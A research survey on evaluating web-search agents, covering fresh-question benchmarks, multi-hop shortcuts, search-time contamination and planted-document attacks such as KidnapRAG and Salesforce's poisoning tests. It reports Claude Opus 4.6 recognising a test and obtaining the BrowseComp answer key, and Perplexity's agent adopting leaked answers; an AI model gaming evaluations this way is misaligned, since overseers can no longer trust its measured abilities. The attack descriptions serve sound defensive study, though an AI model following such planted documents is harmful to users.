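The researchers wanted questions that models could not answer from memory, so they drew on six constantly updated databases of news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sport and earthquakes. They kept events from the previous 90 days, except those that were widely reported or whose answer might still change, such as a film's total takings. Annotators then wrote a multi-step question about each event, with at least one clue that depends on a recent fact. One question asks for the title of an art film made by two companies, one of them named after a method of budgeting from zero.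 The film came out in March 2026.

Other people then looked for flaws in the questions. They rejected a question if older pages could replace all the recent ones, or if any of three annotators solved it within 30 minutes. To find questions with more than one valid answer, they ran four models eight times each and checked the candidate answers by hand. The final set has 335 questions.

Closed-book accuracy on these questions was below 2% for every model. With search, the 11 models tested averaged between 28.0% and 43.2% over four attempts. Five of them illustrate the range of changes:

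| Model | BrowseComp | New benchmark | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3 | 41.5 | −35.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1 | 43.2 | −28.9 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0 | 33.9 | −34.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4 | 28.0 | −32.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.4 | 37.6 | −13.8 |

DeepSeek V3.2 came last of the 11 models on BrowseComp and sixth on the new benchmark. The rank correlation between the two benchmarks was 0.74, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart. With so few models, the difference could easily be due to chance.

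The number of turns is better evidence that agents had to search differently. On BrowseComp, agents finished a noticeable group of questions in very few turns, as they might if they already suspected the answer. That group largely disappeared on the new benchmark.

It is harder to say how much of the fall in accuracy comes from agents no longer being able to rely on memory. People who attempted both benchmarks solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, in similar times. *LiveBrowseComp* concludes that the new questions are no harder to research and that memory must therefore explain the fall. But questions equally hard for people may not be equally hard for agents. All the agents used one search service, which may cover obscure pages from recent weeks less well than older ones.

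The benchmark will also need new questions to keep closed-book scores near zero, because models trained on text from 2026 may memorize these facts.

### Single-hop shortcuts in older benchmarks

Before models memorized so many facts, researchers worried mainly that a model could skip a hop in a multi-hop question. One HotpotQA question asks for the former name of the animal that a Congolese nature reserve was set up to protect. A model is supposed to learn that the reserve protects bonobos, then that people used to call them pygmy chimpanzees. However, only one of the ten paragraphs supplied with the question describes an animal, so a reader can take the former name from it without knowing anything about the reserve.

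Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, built a model that read each paragraph separately and so could not combine facts from two of them. It still reached an F1 of 67.1 on HotpotQA, compared with 69.8 for the best published system at the time. On 200 questions whose two necessary paragraphs share a linking entity, people scored 87.4 with all ten paragraphs and still scored 82.1 with one of the necessary two hidden.

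Min and colleagues then sorted 100 such questions by hand and judged that only 27 needed both hops. Another 35 were easy because the distractors were weak, as in the bonobo example. In 26, part of the question was enough to identify the answer, and 8 asked for a single fact. The remaining 4 had wrong or ambiguous answers.

*Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (2020) formally defined this behaviour as disconnected reasoning, in which the model does not use one supporting fact to select and use the other. Trivedi and colleagues designed MuSiQue to prevent it. They start from the fact that a model that answers each hop correctly with probability p completes a chain of k hops with probability at most pᵏ. With p = 0.8 and four hops, that is about 0.41. If the model can guess the last hop half the time, it scores higher by skipping the first three hops than by following all four.

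Four steps in the construction make skipping less profitable:

1. **Hide the earlier answer.** The question "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" joins "Who was the first President of Namibia?" to "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?". The researchers removed the name from the second part and gave trained models ten paragraphs, one of which contained the answer. If the models could still find it, the pair was no use.
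2. **Hide the paragraphs.** They also rejected a first hop if the models could answer it without reading anything.
3. **Separate training from testing.** No single-hop question, answer or supporting paragraph from the training set appears in the test set.
4. **Use harder distractors.** The distractors come from paragraphs that support other single-hop questions, so they resemble real evidence.

A model limited to one paragraph scored an F1 of 64.8 on HotpotQA, 60.1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 32.0 on MuSiQue. Without the filtering in the first two steps, its MuSiQue score rose to 59.2. With a random split instead of the third step, it rose to 85.1.

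Trivedi and colleagues made a second version in which every question appears twice, once with the paragraphs it needs and once with the answer to one hop missing. A model gets credit only if it recognises which version is answerable. The one-paragraph model scored 2.3 on this test and 35.7 on the ordinary test set.

Only some of this protection carries over to search agents. They search a whole copy of Wikipedia, where many paragraphs describe animals, so weak distractors matter less. The score of Min and colleagues' single-paragraph model fell to 38.4 in that setting. Poor retrieval explains part of the fall, because its score rose from 39.1 to 53.1 when the researchers added the right paragraphs to the 500 that a keyword search had found. The filters for memory carry over less well, because they removed questions that language models of 2021 could answer unaided, and current models know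 far more.

### Questions that give away the path

A question can also make an agent's work easier by describing the route to the answer. *Demystifying deep search* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of hint, using the Australian footballer Kane Cornes as an example:

- **A path hint** names the steps. "Who is the husband of the stepmother of the brother of Kane Cornes?" tells the agent to look for a brother, then a stepmother, then her husband. HotpotQA questions often have this form, and so does the lighthouse question.
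- **A specification hint** lists enough attributes to identify the answer. For example, a question might ask for a radio presenter and former footballer who is at least 20 years older than his wife, a candidate in the 2007 election. The agent has to find someone who fits. BrowseComp questions work this way.

One question in the paper's benchmark, WebDetective, is just "Who is the father of Kane Cornes?" To build these questions, the researchers took simple questions about Wikipedia articles and blocked the direct link between the subject and the answer. A program then found the shortest remaining route through Wikipedia's links. For Cornes, the route goes through his brother and stepmother to her husband, Graham Cornes.

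A question was kept only if a large language model failed to answer it without the evidence, succeeded with all of it and failed again when any one piece was missing. Two researchers then reviewed about 450 of the surviving questions and accepted 200. During the test, agents search a version of Wikipedia that masks the names along the route. An agent can discover each page only by visiting the one before it, so it cannot search for Graham Cornes directly or find his name beside his son's in an unrelated article.

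Because the route is known, the benchmark can separate three abilities that a single accuracy score mixes together.

An agent has sufficient knowledge if it visited every page on the route or can supply the missing facts from memory. A program tests its memory with fill-in-the-blank prompts such as "Kane Cornes has brother ___". An agent that took another route also has sufficient knowledge if a judge can answer the question from the pages it read.

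**Use of the facts** is an F1 score. Among questions with sufficient knowledge, recall is the share that the agent answered correctly. Precision is the share of its attempted answers that were both correct and backed by sufficient knowledge.

Another F1 score, for refusal, measures whether the agent declined to answer when, and only when, its knowledge was insufficient. The benchmark's combined score is the average of the two F1 scores multiplied by the share of questions for which the agent had sufficient knowledge, so an agent cannot do well by searching little and refusing everything.

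The researchers tested 25 models from 2025. All the figures below are percentages.

| Model | Had sufficient knowledge | Use of facts (F1) | Refusal (F1) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-Pro | 71.0 | 49.4 | 9.4 | 56.0 |
| GPT-5 | 79.0 | 49.6 | 8.9 | 50.5 |
| Grok-4 | 74.0 | 56.2 | 37.6 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 72.5 | 24.2 | 6.6 | 21.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16.0 | 10.7 | 23.6 | 24.0 |
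| Doubao-1.6-Flash | 54.5 | 19.5 | 54.0 | 13.5 |

GPT-5 and Grok-4 answered the same number of questions correctly, but Grok-4 was much better at declining to answer when it lacked the facts. Accuracy alone can mislead. GPT-OSS-120B answered 48 of the 200 questions correctly but had sufficient knowledge for only 32, so it reached at least 16 of its correct answers without a complete chain of evidence.

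The paper concludes that combining facts is now a bigger obstacle than finding them. This seems to conflict with GPT-4.1's 93.49% on BrowseComp-Plus when it received every supporting document, but the two tests require different things. GPT-4.1 received a set of relevant documents and a question full of clues, while a WebDetective agent has to recognise which facts matter among everything it has read. The agent was also credited with some facts that were only in its memory, and a fill-in-the-blank prompt points directly to the fact it needs to recall. Some of what the benchmark counts as failing to combine facts may therefore be a failure to work out which facts lead to the answer.

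The routes are also rather artificial, since in the ordinary Wikipedia the father's name is on Kane Cornes's own page. The benchmark is better evidence of how well agents explore without directions than of how well they answer typical questions.

### Is it a fault to check a remembered answer?

Guessing an answer and then looking it up is often an efficient way to do research. WebDetective rewards this in its search score, which gives extra credit when an agent searches, fills the gaps from memory and reaches the right answer in no more steps than the standard route.

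Suppose an agent remembers that Tarrow died in Osmere, searches for "Ines Tarrow Osmere", reads P2 and cites it. The user gets a correct answer and a passage that supports it, but the score is a flawed way to compare how well agents search because it partly reflects memory. The shortcut is a problem for the user only if the agent would have given the same answer whatever the search returned, which would be tool-call hacking.

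Questions on which the model remembers a wrong answer are therefore more revealing. In *Accurate but Not Humble*, Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) picked out BrowseComp questions on which a model gave a wrong answer without tools and stood by it when asked to verify it. They compared these with questions whose answers the model either knew or had no firm view about. Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 answered 55.2% of the first group correctly and 44.0% of the second. For GPT-5 in an agent called OpenHands, the figures were 29.4% and 28.3%.

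A confident wrong belief therefore did not stop these agents from finding the right answer, which is some evidence that agents don't merely look for support for what they already think. But the two groups contain different questions, and those in the first may have been easier to research.

Sun and colleagues also found that some of the more accurate agents noticed a conflict while working but then gave a wrong final answer without mentioning any uncertainty.

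Another way to study guesses is to invent the facts, so that no model can have memorized them. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) builds fictional worlds with known answers and varies the hypothesis a user suggests at the start. If the agent ends up wrong, one can tell from the log whether it never found the opposing evidence, found it but did not open it, or read it and still answered wrongly. The order of the evidence, which the study also varied, appeared to affect final answers more when agents searched for and opened documents themselves than when they received everything in full at the start.

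### How memory can distort attack rates

Rousseau and colleagues' warning about false evidence also applies to planted documents, because an agent that resists one may just have memorized the right answer. It might reject P5, the planted passage, yet accept a similar passage about a lighthouse absent from its training data. With no attack, the same agent may look well grounded because it cites P2, even if it answered from memory.

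Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested how well memory protects agents against false search results. Fourteen models answered 418 factual questions using live web search, while another model rewrote the search results to contain a plausible false answer, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one. An attack succeeded if the agent's final answer used the false information. Only cases in which the false information appeared in the search results were eligible.

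The average success rate was 68.0%. It was still 56.4% on questions that a model had answered correctly in at least two of three attempts without tools, ranging from 21.3% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 76.4% for GPT-5.4 nano. In a smaller test of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, the rates on questions the models could already answer were between 33.3% and 40.0%. Without tools, all 14 models in the main test correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several answered Albert II after reading altered search results.

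Yang, Song and colleagues found the same pattern on MuSiQue. Agents used the false answer in 58.9% of eligible cases, and in 47.3% of the eligible cases where they had known the right answer. Knowing the right answer thus offers some protection, but not much. *DenialRAG* (2026) also notes that models often follow a retrieved passage over their own knowledge if the passage is coherent and seems authoritative.

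The choice of questions can therefore change the measured rate even when the agent stays the same. On average, the models answered 54.7% of the factual questions correctly without tools. Together with the two success rates, this implies that false answers succeeded on roughly 80% or more of the questions the models did not know. A benchmark made entirely of unfamiliar questions might give a rate well above 68.0%, while one full of well-known facts might give a rate closer to 56.4%.

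These experiments do not directly measure the effect of planted documents, because they replaced the true answer in the search results. An outsider who adds P5 leaves P2 in place, and an agent that sees both passages may be harder to fool. None of these studies compared how often planted documents succeed on old and recent facts, which would be the clearest test of whether memory hides an agent's weakness.

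The effect of an agent's guesses on what it retrieves is also untested. An agent that wrongly suspects Dunhallow and searches for "Ines Tarrow Dunhallow" would be more likely to find P5, while one that correctly suspects Osmere would be more likely to find P2. Path hints could similarly help an attacker, because a question that names its steps makes the agent's queries easier to predict.

Researchers can reduce the uncertainty by asking every question closed-book first, then reporting the attack success rate separately for the questions the model answered correctly at that stage and those it did not. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) complements this for systems that answer from retrieved passages. It compares answers to the same question with and without the attack, and includes controls that test whether an answer depends on what the system retrieved.

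## Agents that retrieve the benchmark's own answers

An agent with live web access may find a benchmark's answers online even if it hasn't memorized them. People copy questions and answers to dataset sites, forums and blogs, and an ordinary search can return these copies. Search-time contamination occurs when an agent taking a test retrieves web pages that reveal the test's questions or answers.

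Suppose someone posts the lighthouse question on a quiz site with "Answer: Osmere" beneath it. An agent that retrieves this page, P6, can skip both hops and still answer correctly. If it cites P6, the citation passes the proof-of-retrieval check, and a judge of support will probably accept it too, because the page states the answer.

### Leaks from one dataset site

Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) named the problem in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. They ran three of Perplexity's search agents on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE, 2,500 expert-written questions), SimpleQA (short factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). A program flagged an attempt if any retrieved page's URL contained both the benchmark's name and "huggingface" (the name of a popular dataset-sharing site).

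It flagged about 3.4% of attempts on HLE, 1.0% to 1.2% on SimpleQA and 1.9% to 4.2% on GPQA. Access to the official copies of HLE and GPQA is restricted, but other users had uploaded open copies. In one log, the agent worked out its own answer, then found the dataset's answer and gave that instead.

These rates cover one website, so the agents may have found leaks elsewhere. The rates also depend on the search tool. Agents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic almost never retrieved a page from the dataset site, perhaps because their tools could not read its previews.

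### Why rerunning the questions is better evidence

Researchers can estimate how much a leak raises a score by comparing the agent's accuracy on contaminated and clean questions, or by blocking the leaking pages and running the contaminated questions again.

Han, Mankikar and colleagues found that Perplexity's Deep Research agent scored over 20 percentage points higher on contaminated HLE questions than on clean ones. On GPQA, accuracy was slightly lower on contaminated questions than on clean ones. But when the researchers blocked the dataset site and reran the contaminated questions, accuracy fell by about 15%, and the Deep Research agent's accuracy fell on GPQA as well.

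The first comparison, between clean and contaminated questions, can miss the effect of leaks because the two groups contain different questions. Suppose an agent can answer 80% of the clean questions but only 50% of the contaminated ones without leaked answers, and leaks raise the second figure to 80%. The agent then scores the same on both groups, although leaks added 30 points on the contaminated one. The comparison can also overstate the effect if the contaminated questions are easier.

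Rerunning the benchmark with a site blocked keeps the questions the same, but some answers will change by chance because agents vary from one attempt to the next. Blocking a whole site may also remove useful pages, and copies of the answers remain available elsewhere.

To look for those other copies, Han, Mankikar and colleagues limited searches to pages dated before each benchmark's release. Scores on HLE and SimpleQA were lower than with unrestricted search. Newer pages therefore helped, but some may simply have contained better information, and the date filter relied on incomplete records.

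About 3% of HLE questions are affected, so a 15-point loss on those questions would lower the overall score by only about half a point. That could still change the ranking of leading models when their scores are close.

### Three levels of leak

A page on a dataset site may show only the questions, or only a description of the benchmark. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, therefore distinguish three levels:

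| Level | What the agent retrieves | How the researchers detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark metadata | A search result whose address suggests a benchmark or a question bank | Matching the address against a list of patterns |
| Question context | The question's wording, or the text it came from, without the answer | Measuring the longest run of text shared with the question |
| Explicit answer | The question together with its correct answer | An LLM judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro |

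The metadata detector is the least reliable. Its patterns include GitHub and exam-preparation sites, but also common words such as "test" and "question", so a page about a blood test could match. It also fails to flag some pages it should, because their sites are not on the list.

To score question context, the program divides the length of the longest shared run by the length of the question. P6 would score 1 because it repeats the whole lighthouse question, while P2 would score close to 0.

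At this level, Wang and colleagues count the article behind a question as leaked context. On a search benchmark like HotpotQA, however, that article is the evidence an agent is supposed to find, so only a copy of the question itself would be suspicious.

The judge flags an answer leak only if a page contains long verbatim stretches of the question paired with the right answer. Similar questions and general medical information do not count. Wang and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with human labels on two benchmarks. On MedQA, about 95% of the flagged cases were real leaks, but the researchers did not measure how many leaks the judge missed. On the first 160 questions of Medbullets, every flagged case was a real leak, and the judge found 83.3% of the leaks. The whole Medbullets run produced only ten flagged turns, so both figures are rough. The researchers report no such check for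 the other two detectors.

### Leaked answers on medical benchmarks

The main experiment used Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent from Alibaba that records its searches and reasoning in full. The six benchmarks consist mostly of multiple-choice medical questions, many from licensing and entrance exams. HLE-149 is a checked set of biology and chemistry questions from HLE. All figures below are percentages except the number of questions. The leak columns include every question for which the judge found an explicit answer.

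| Benchmark | Questions | Answer leaked | Accuracy when leaked | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3 | 95 | 72.5 | 87.3 |
| MMLU (medical) | 544 | 7.7 | 98 | 92.0 | 94.9 |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0 | 89 | 73.2 | 76.2 |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7 | 97 | 89.0 | 91.3 |
| HLE-149 | 149 | 2.0 | 100 | 15.4 | 24.8 |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9 | 74 | 28.4 | 40.6 |

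The agent found the answers to nearly a quarter of the MedMCQA questions, 507 in all. This benchmark dates from 2022, and exam sites and forums reproduce its questions widely. When an answer had leaked, accuracy was around 95% or higher on four of the six benchmarks. The HLE-149 figure is based on three questions and the Medbullets figure on nine.

The order of events also suggests that the agent used the leaks. On MedMCQA, its working answer was correct in 19% of cases on the turn when it retrieved a leaked answer and in 79% one turn later. The first figure is low partly because a turn with no working answer counted as wrong. Some sites listed the options in a different order, which misled the agent at first.

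Wang and colleagues also modelled how soon the agent reached a correct answer. After an answer leak, the agent was 2.2 to 8.9 times as likely to reach one on any given turn, depending on the benchmark. After a metadata leak, it was less likely to do so on five of the six benchmarks. A suspicious web address therefore does not reliably show that the agent gained anything.

The paper also estimates that scores are inflated by up to 4%, which is much less certain. The figure matches a gap on HLE-149, where the agent scored 24.8% on all the questions and 20.8% on the 77 without a metadata leak. But the agent retrieved explicit answers to only three of the 149 questions, which could have added at most two points to its overall score. On MedMCQA, where leaks were most common, the agent scored lower overall (87.3%) than on the questions without a metadata leak (90.2%).

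Searching raised the MedMCQA score by about 15 points, and some of that gain surely came from leaked answers. But searching also raised the MedXpertQA score by 12 points with almost no leaked answers, so search can help a great deal without them. Rerunning the 507 questions with the leaking pages blocked would show how much the leaks contributed.

An agent with a high leak rate may gain little accuracy from it. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with search, but its score without search was already 97%, which left little room for improvement. The leak rate for Step Deep Research, a commercial agent whose search tool favours Chinese sources, was 9%.

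None of these benchmarks is a standard multi-hop set, and the rates do not apply to those sets. For example, an agent that searches a local copy of Wikipedia for HotpotQA answers cannot come across a quiz site. The rates are more relevant to BrowseComp, which agents normally attempt on the live web.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the BrowseComp answer key

In March 2026, Anthropic reported in a blog post, *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance*, that in two runs its model Claude Opus 4.6 inferred that it was being tested, identified the benchmark, and obtained the answer key. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test*, the model went through a list of known benchmarks and ruled out another one before identifying BrowseComp. The OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an entry in an AI incident monitor,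 treats the behaviour as a threat to the integrity of evaluations.

Anthropic then corrected its published scores. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives two corrections, one for a team of agents working under a coordinator and one for the best result by a single agent:

| | Team of agents | Single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions that an improved check flagged | 11 | 3 |
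| What Anthropic did | Blocked the leaks and reran the questions | Marked the solutions wrong |
| Correct answers lost | 3 | 3 |
| Change in score | 86.81% → 86.57% | 83.97% → 83.73% |

The single agent's score and the team's score both fell by 0.24 points, but for different reasons. In the team's rerun, 8 of the 11 answers were still correct. If Anthropic had marked all 11 wrong, as it did for the single agent, the team's score would have fallen to about 85.9%.

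The rerun is a better estimate of what the agents can do without leaks, but it gives them a second attempt only at questions they had already answered correctly, and it may miss a leak that remains unblocked. Marking every flagged solution wrong gives a stricter score, since the agents could have solved some of those questions without leaks. The effect on the score is small either way, so the case matters mainly for what the model did.

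### Accidental exposure and deliberate search

The two runs account for at most two of the 11 flagged solutions. The other nine or more must have come from elsewhere, most likely from pages that an ordinary search happened to return.

An agent that comes across P6 while looking up the Velmora Lighthouse has run into a flaw in the test, but one that starts looking for the benchmark's answer key has switched from answering the question to finding out which answer will be marked correct. Perplexity's agent falls between these cases. It did not go looking for the HLE answer, as far as the published example shows, but it did choose the dataset's answer over its own.

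A deliberate search for a benchmark's answers and an ordinary search can retrieve the same page, so researchers have to look at the agent's queries and reasoning to tell them apart. A query that names a benchmark or asks for its answers is good evidence of a deliberate search. A suspicious address in the results is poor evidence, because a search engine may return an exam site for an ordinary medical query, although Wang and colleagues treat such addresses as a sign of what the agent intends.

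Blocking a page that contains the benchmark's answers is usually enough if the agent found it by accident, but an agent that deliberately searches for the answer key can look for another copy.

Whether an agent breaks the rules by deliberately searching for a benchmark's answers depends on its instructions. A prompt that asks for the correct answer and provides web access does not obviously forbid looking up the answer key. Han, Mankikar and colleagues suggest testing whether encouraging or discouraging cheating changes how often agents retrieve contaminated pages. If agents kept looking for answer keys after being explicitly told not to, that would be more serious than the BrowseComp case.

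### What each countermeasure misses

| Countermeasure | What it prevents or finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking listed addresses | Known copies of the benchmark | Unlisted and newly published copies |
| Blocking pages that name the benchmark | Copies on any site, if they use the name | Copies without the name |
| Using a fixed collection | New leaks from the live web | Leaks already in the collection; memorised answers |
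| Keeping questions private | Public copies of the dataset | Leaks through search queries and published logs |
| Writing fresh questions | Older copies and memories | Copies made after release |
| Reviewing trajectories | Leaks that other measures let through | Cases the reviewer overlooks; agents with hidden logs |

Blocklists are difficult to complete. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) lists 40 address patterns for HLE and 14 for BrowseComp. The HLE list includes homework sites, two posts on X and a discussion on Hacker News. For BrowseComp, Anthropic also blocks any page that contains the benchmark's name. This would catch a copy on an unlisted site, but it would miss P6 if the quiz site did not say where the question came from.

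Anthropic reran earlier models with the improved BrowseComp blocklist to make their scores comparable. It also changed how the models reason and handle long contexts in those reruns, so the new scores do not show the effect of the blocklist alone.

An agent restricted to reputable sources can still retrieve benchmark answers. Valyu, an agent that appears to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, had no leaks on the 100 MedQA questions. Wang and colleagues then gave it 100 questions from PubMedQA, a benchmark made from PubMed articles, and found contamination in 65 by one count in the paper and 78 by another. Some of this may be legitimate research, since a person would also look in the source article. With a fixed collection such as BrowseComp-Plus, researchers can check in advance whether the documents overlap with the benchmark.

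Restricting an agent's searches does not remove answers that the model learned in training. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that some BrowseComp answers had leaked online, could not easily be identified and had probably entered the training data of Claude Mythos Preview. The model answered 24.0% of the questions correctly without tools or extended reasoning, compared with 86.9% with tools. Some of the answers given without tools came with long deductions, so the model may not have memorised them. Among short responses, 15.1% were correct, which Anthropic considers a better upper limit on memorisation.

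Testing an agent on private questions can make them public. The agent sends parts of each question to a search company, and researchers may later publish the agent's logs. Han, Mankikar and colleagues recommend releasing full trajectories so that others can check for contamination, but warn that shared logs can spread benchmark data. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents*, a commentary on LessWrong, discusses a less familiar route: agents' searches leave traces on the web that later agents may find.

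Many datasets contain a canary string, a distinctive piece of text that lets developers find the data and exclude it from training. Han, Mankikar and colleagues found copies of HLE and GPQA from which someone had removed the string.

New questions, such as those in LiveBrowseComp, avoid old copies, but lower scores on them may partly reflect how the questions were written. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues used the same material to make two kinds of questions, one written by a language model and the other made by blanking out words, and the two showed very different patterns over time.

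Of these measures, only reviewing trajectories can show what an agent did with a leak. For HLE, Anthropic has a model read every transcript and flag possible contamination. People check the flagged cases, and confirmed ones count as wrong. But the reviewing model can also miss cases. After the first scores for Claude Opus 4.6 appeared, an improved check found three more cases on HLE and the three in the single-agent BrowseComp run.

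Simpler text checks work better for long answers than for short ones. *Agent2World* (2025), which concerns agents that write code and formal descriptions of simulated worlds, compared everything the agent retrieved with the reference solutions. It counted any shared run of ten words or symbols as contamination and found none in 50 cases. The same check would not work for the lighthouse question, because its answer is one word. A program would have to look for the question's wording instead, and it would miss a forum post that rephrased the question.

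## Planted documents that redirect a multi-step search

A planted document can change an agent's answer only if a search returns it and the agent then believes it. P5 in the lighthouse example fails if no search returns it, or if the agent reads it but trusts P2. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Deep Research Agents*, a survey of 34 studies, treat these as two different kinds of failure. For an attack that relies on one document, the success rate is a product:

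attack success rate = share of questions for which a search returns the document × share of those for which the agent gives the target answer

### Being found and being believed

Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well* comes close to measuring the two shares separately. It paired each of 641 BrowseComp questions with a wrong answer that a strong model had given after searching the web. A language model then wrote a page supporting that wrong answer. The attack succeeded if the agent's final answer matched the wrong answer exactly.

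When the researchers put the planted page directly into the search results, agents running two open OpenAI models gave the target answer to about 80% of the questions. In another test, the researchers added the planted pages to a collection of more than 100,000 ordinary documents that the agents had to search. The agent running the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, gave the target answer to 22.9% of the questions, and its accuracy fell from 21.9% to 9.0%.

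If an agent accepts the answer on a planted page as often when it finds the page as when it is given the page directly, searches returned the page for only about 29% of the questions (0.229 ÷ 0.80). Most of the failed attacks would then have failed because the search didn't return the page, and few because the agent rejected the page's answer. The target answers were also unusually plausible, since a capable model had already chosen each of them.

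An outsider can sometimes alter a page that already ranks well in search results instead of trying to get a new one ranked. Luo and colleagues describe an attack of this kind called WARP, which changes about 13 words on a page of user-written content. Agents retrieved the altered page in 57% to 76% of research runs. Unreliable material can also reach agents without an attacker. *SafeSearch* (2025), an early test of search agents on unreliable sources, found that low-quality sites such as content farms often appear in search results. It also recounts how a developer lost about $2,500 after using code that ChatGPT had taken from an unreliable GitHub page.

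### How repeated searching helps and hurts

Much of the research on planted documents builds on PoisonedRAG, a 2025 attack on systems that search once and write their answer from the results. *KidnapRAG* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains that such attacks work less well on search agents because an agent can compare a planted passage with what it already knows, discard it and search again. In one example from the paper, an agent asked whether two plants are both orchids finds a planted passage stating that the obvious answer is wrong. The agent notes the conflict, returns to the question and looks up the second plant.

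However, each new search is another chance to retrieve a planted document. If every search has the same independent chance p of returning one, the chance that at least one of n searches does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 5%, this is 5% for one search, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. An agent's searches are not independent, because its queries tend to resemble each other, but the risk still grows with the number of topics it looks up.

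An agent also bases its next query on what it has just read, so a false passage can keep true evidence out of later results. Suppose an outsider plants P7, which names Edwin Sarre as the designer of the Velmora Lighthouse, and P8, which gives Dunhallow as the town where Sarre died. An agent that believes P7 will search for Sarre's death and find P8. The collection still contains the right answer, but the agent will probably never see P2, because P2 is about Tarrow and the agent is searching for Sarre.

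After reading a planted page, the agents in Salesforce's tests made fewer searches and reported more confidence. They stopped looking for an answer and tried to confirm the one they had, often giving it even when they found no support. The success rate was about the same whether the page appeared in the first search or the fifth, although the larger model recovered slightly more correct answers when the page came late.

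### Documents that change the next query

KidnapRAG exploits the way search agents base new queries on what they have read. The attacker first asks a public search agent the question and records the queries it displays. The attacker then plants documents that match those queries and lead the agent to look up another topic first. The attacker has invented that topic, so the next search returns only the attacker's pages. These suggest further searches, and the last page gives the answer the attacker wants.

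Choi, Kim and colleagues tested two agent designs: ReAct, a simple loop of reasoning and searching, and WebThinker, which suits models trained to reason at length. They ran each design with two models on 100 questions per benchmark. They counted an attack as successful if the agent's final output contained the target answer, and they included every question. Clean accuracy is the share of responses that contain the correct answer without an attack.

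In each cell, the first number is clean accuracy and the second is KidnapRAG's success rate. The number in brackets is the success rate of the best rival attack, in which each document is designed to produce the target answer on its own. All numbers are percentages.

| Agent | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, Qwen2.5-32B | 68 / 39 (35) | 60 / 54 (53) | 32 / 66 (61) |
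| ReAct, Llama-3.3-70B | 75 / 64 (16) | 54 / 62 (18) | 38 / 78 (21) |
| WebThinker, QwQ-32B | 71 / 51 (4) | 57 / 46 (8) | 23 / 57 (18) |
| WebThinker, DeepSeek-R1-32B | 68 / 23 (9) | 58 / 39 (10) | 17 / 53 (7) |

The chain did far better than documents used on their own against three of the four agents. On the Qwen agent, the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance.

The comparison somewhat favours KidnapRAG because Choi, Kim and colleagues tried five chain lengths and reported the best one for each agent and benchmark. On HotpotQA, the attack's success rate against the QwQ agent rose from 19% with no linking documents to 51% with three, then fell to 31% with four. Against the DeepSeek agent, the shortest chain succeeded 3% of the time, less often than the best rival attack.

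Putting the same content into one document is a better test of the chain. This cut the success rate for the QwQ agent on HotpotQA from 51% to 6%, so the order in which the agent encounters the material matters a great deal.

These rates measure how often agents output one harmful phrase, not how often they accept a false fact. The phrase was the same for every question, and the last document in the chain contains an instruction to output it. This puts PoisonedRAG at a disadvantage, because its documents support false claims, and the phrase is unrelated to a question about, say, orchids. PoisonedRAG succeeded in 0% to 10% of cases, but it still lowered accuracy, for example from 23% to 8% for the QwQ agent on MuSiQue. Single documents might succeed much more often with a plausible target such as "Dunhallow", as they did in Salesforce's tests.

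### Why the rate was highest on MuSiQue

Every agent in the table had its lowest clean accuracy and its highest attack success rate on MuSiQue, possibly because an agent with no good answer of its own is more likely to follow a planted suggestion. This cannot fully explain the attack's success, because it also worked on questions the agents could answer without it. The Llama agent got only 25 HotpotQA questions wrong without the attack, but the attack succeeded on 64, at least 39 of which the agent had answered correctly.

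Having fewer competing documents may also help the attacker. The MuSiQue collection had 48,315 documents, compared with 125,760 for 2WikiMultiHopQA and more than 5.2 million for HotpotQA. But a small collection also makes the true evidence easier to find. The attackers planted five documents for each query, and WebThinker's search tool returned five results, so planted documents that ranked well could take all five places whatever the size of the collection.

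The number of planted documents may matter more. MuSiQue questions have up to four hops, so an agent probably makes more queries, and each extra query brought five more planted documents. Choi, Kim and colleagues do not report how many queries the agents made on each benchmark, but another of their experiments fits this explanation. When the attacker could not see the agent's queries, the success rate for the QwQ agent on MuSiQue fell from 57% to 30%, slightly below its rates on the other two benchmarks. The DeepSeek agent's rate on MuSiQue fell from 53% to 33%, while its HotpotQA rate stayed at 23%. The high rates on MuSiQue therefore seem to depend partly on matching documents to each query. Planting more documents is not enough by itself, though, since PoisonedRAG had the same allowance and did no better on MuSiQue than on HotpotQA.

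None of these explanations accounts for the results after the researchers changed the target answer to a database command. MuSiQue still had the highest rate for three agents, but for the QwQ agent it now had the lowest, at 30%, compared with 60% on HotpotQA and 56% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The questions and collections had not changed, so the choice of target answer must also matter. Giving every question the same number of planted documents, in one shared collection, would help separate these causes.

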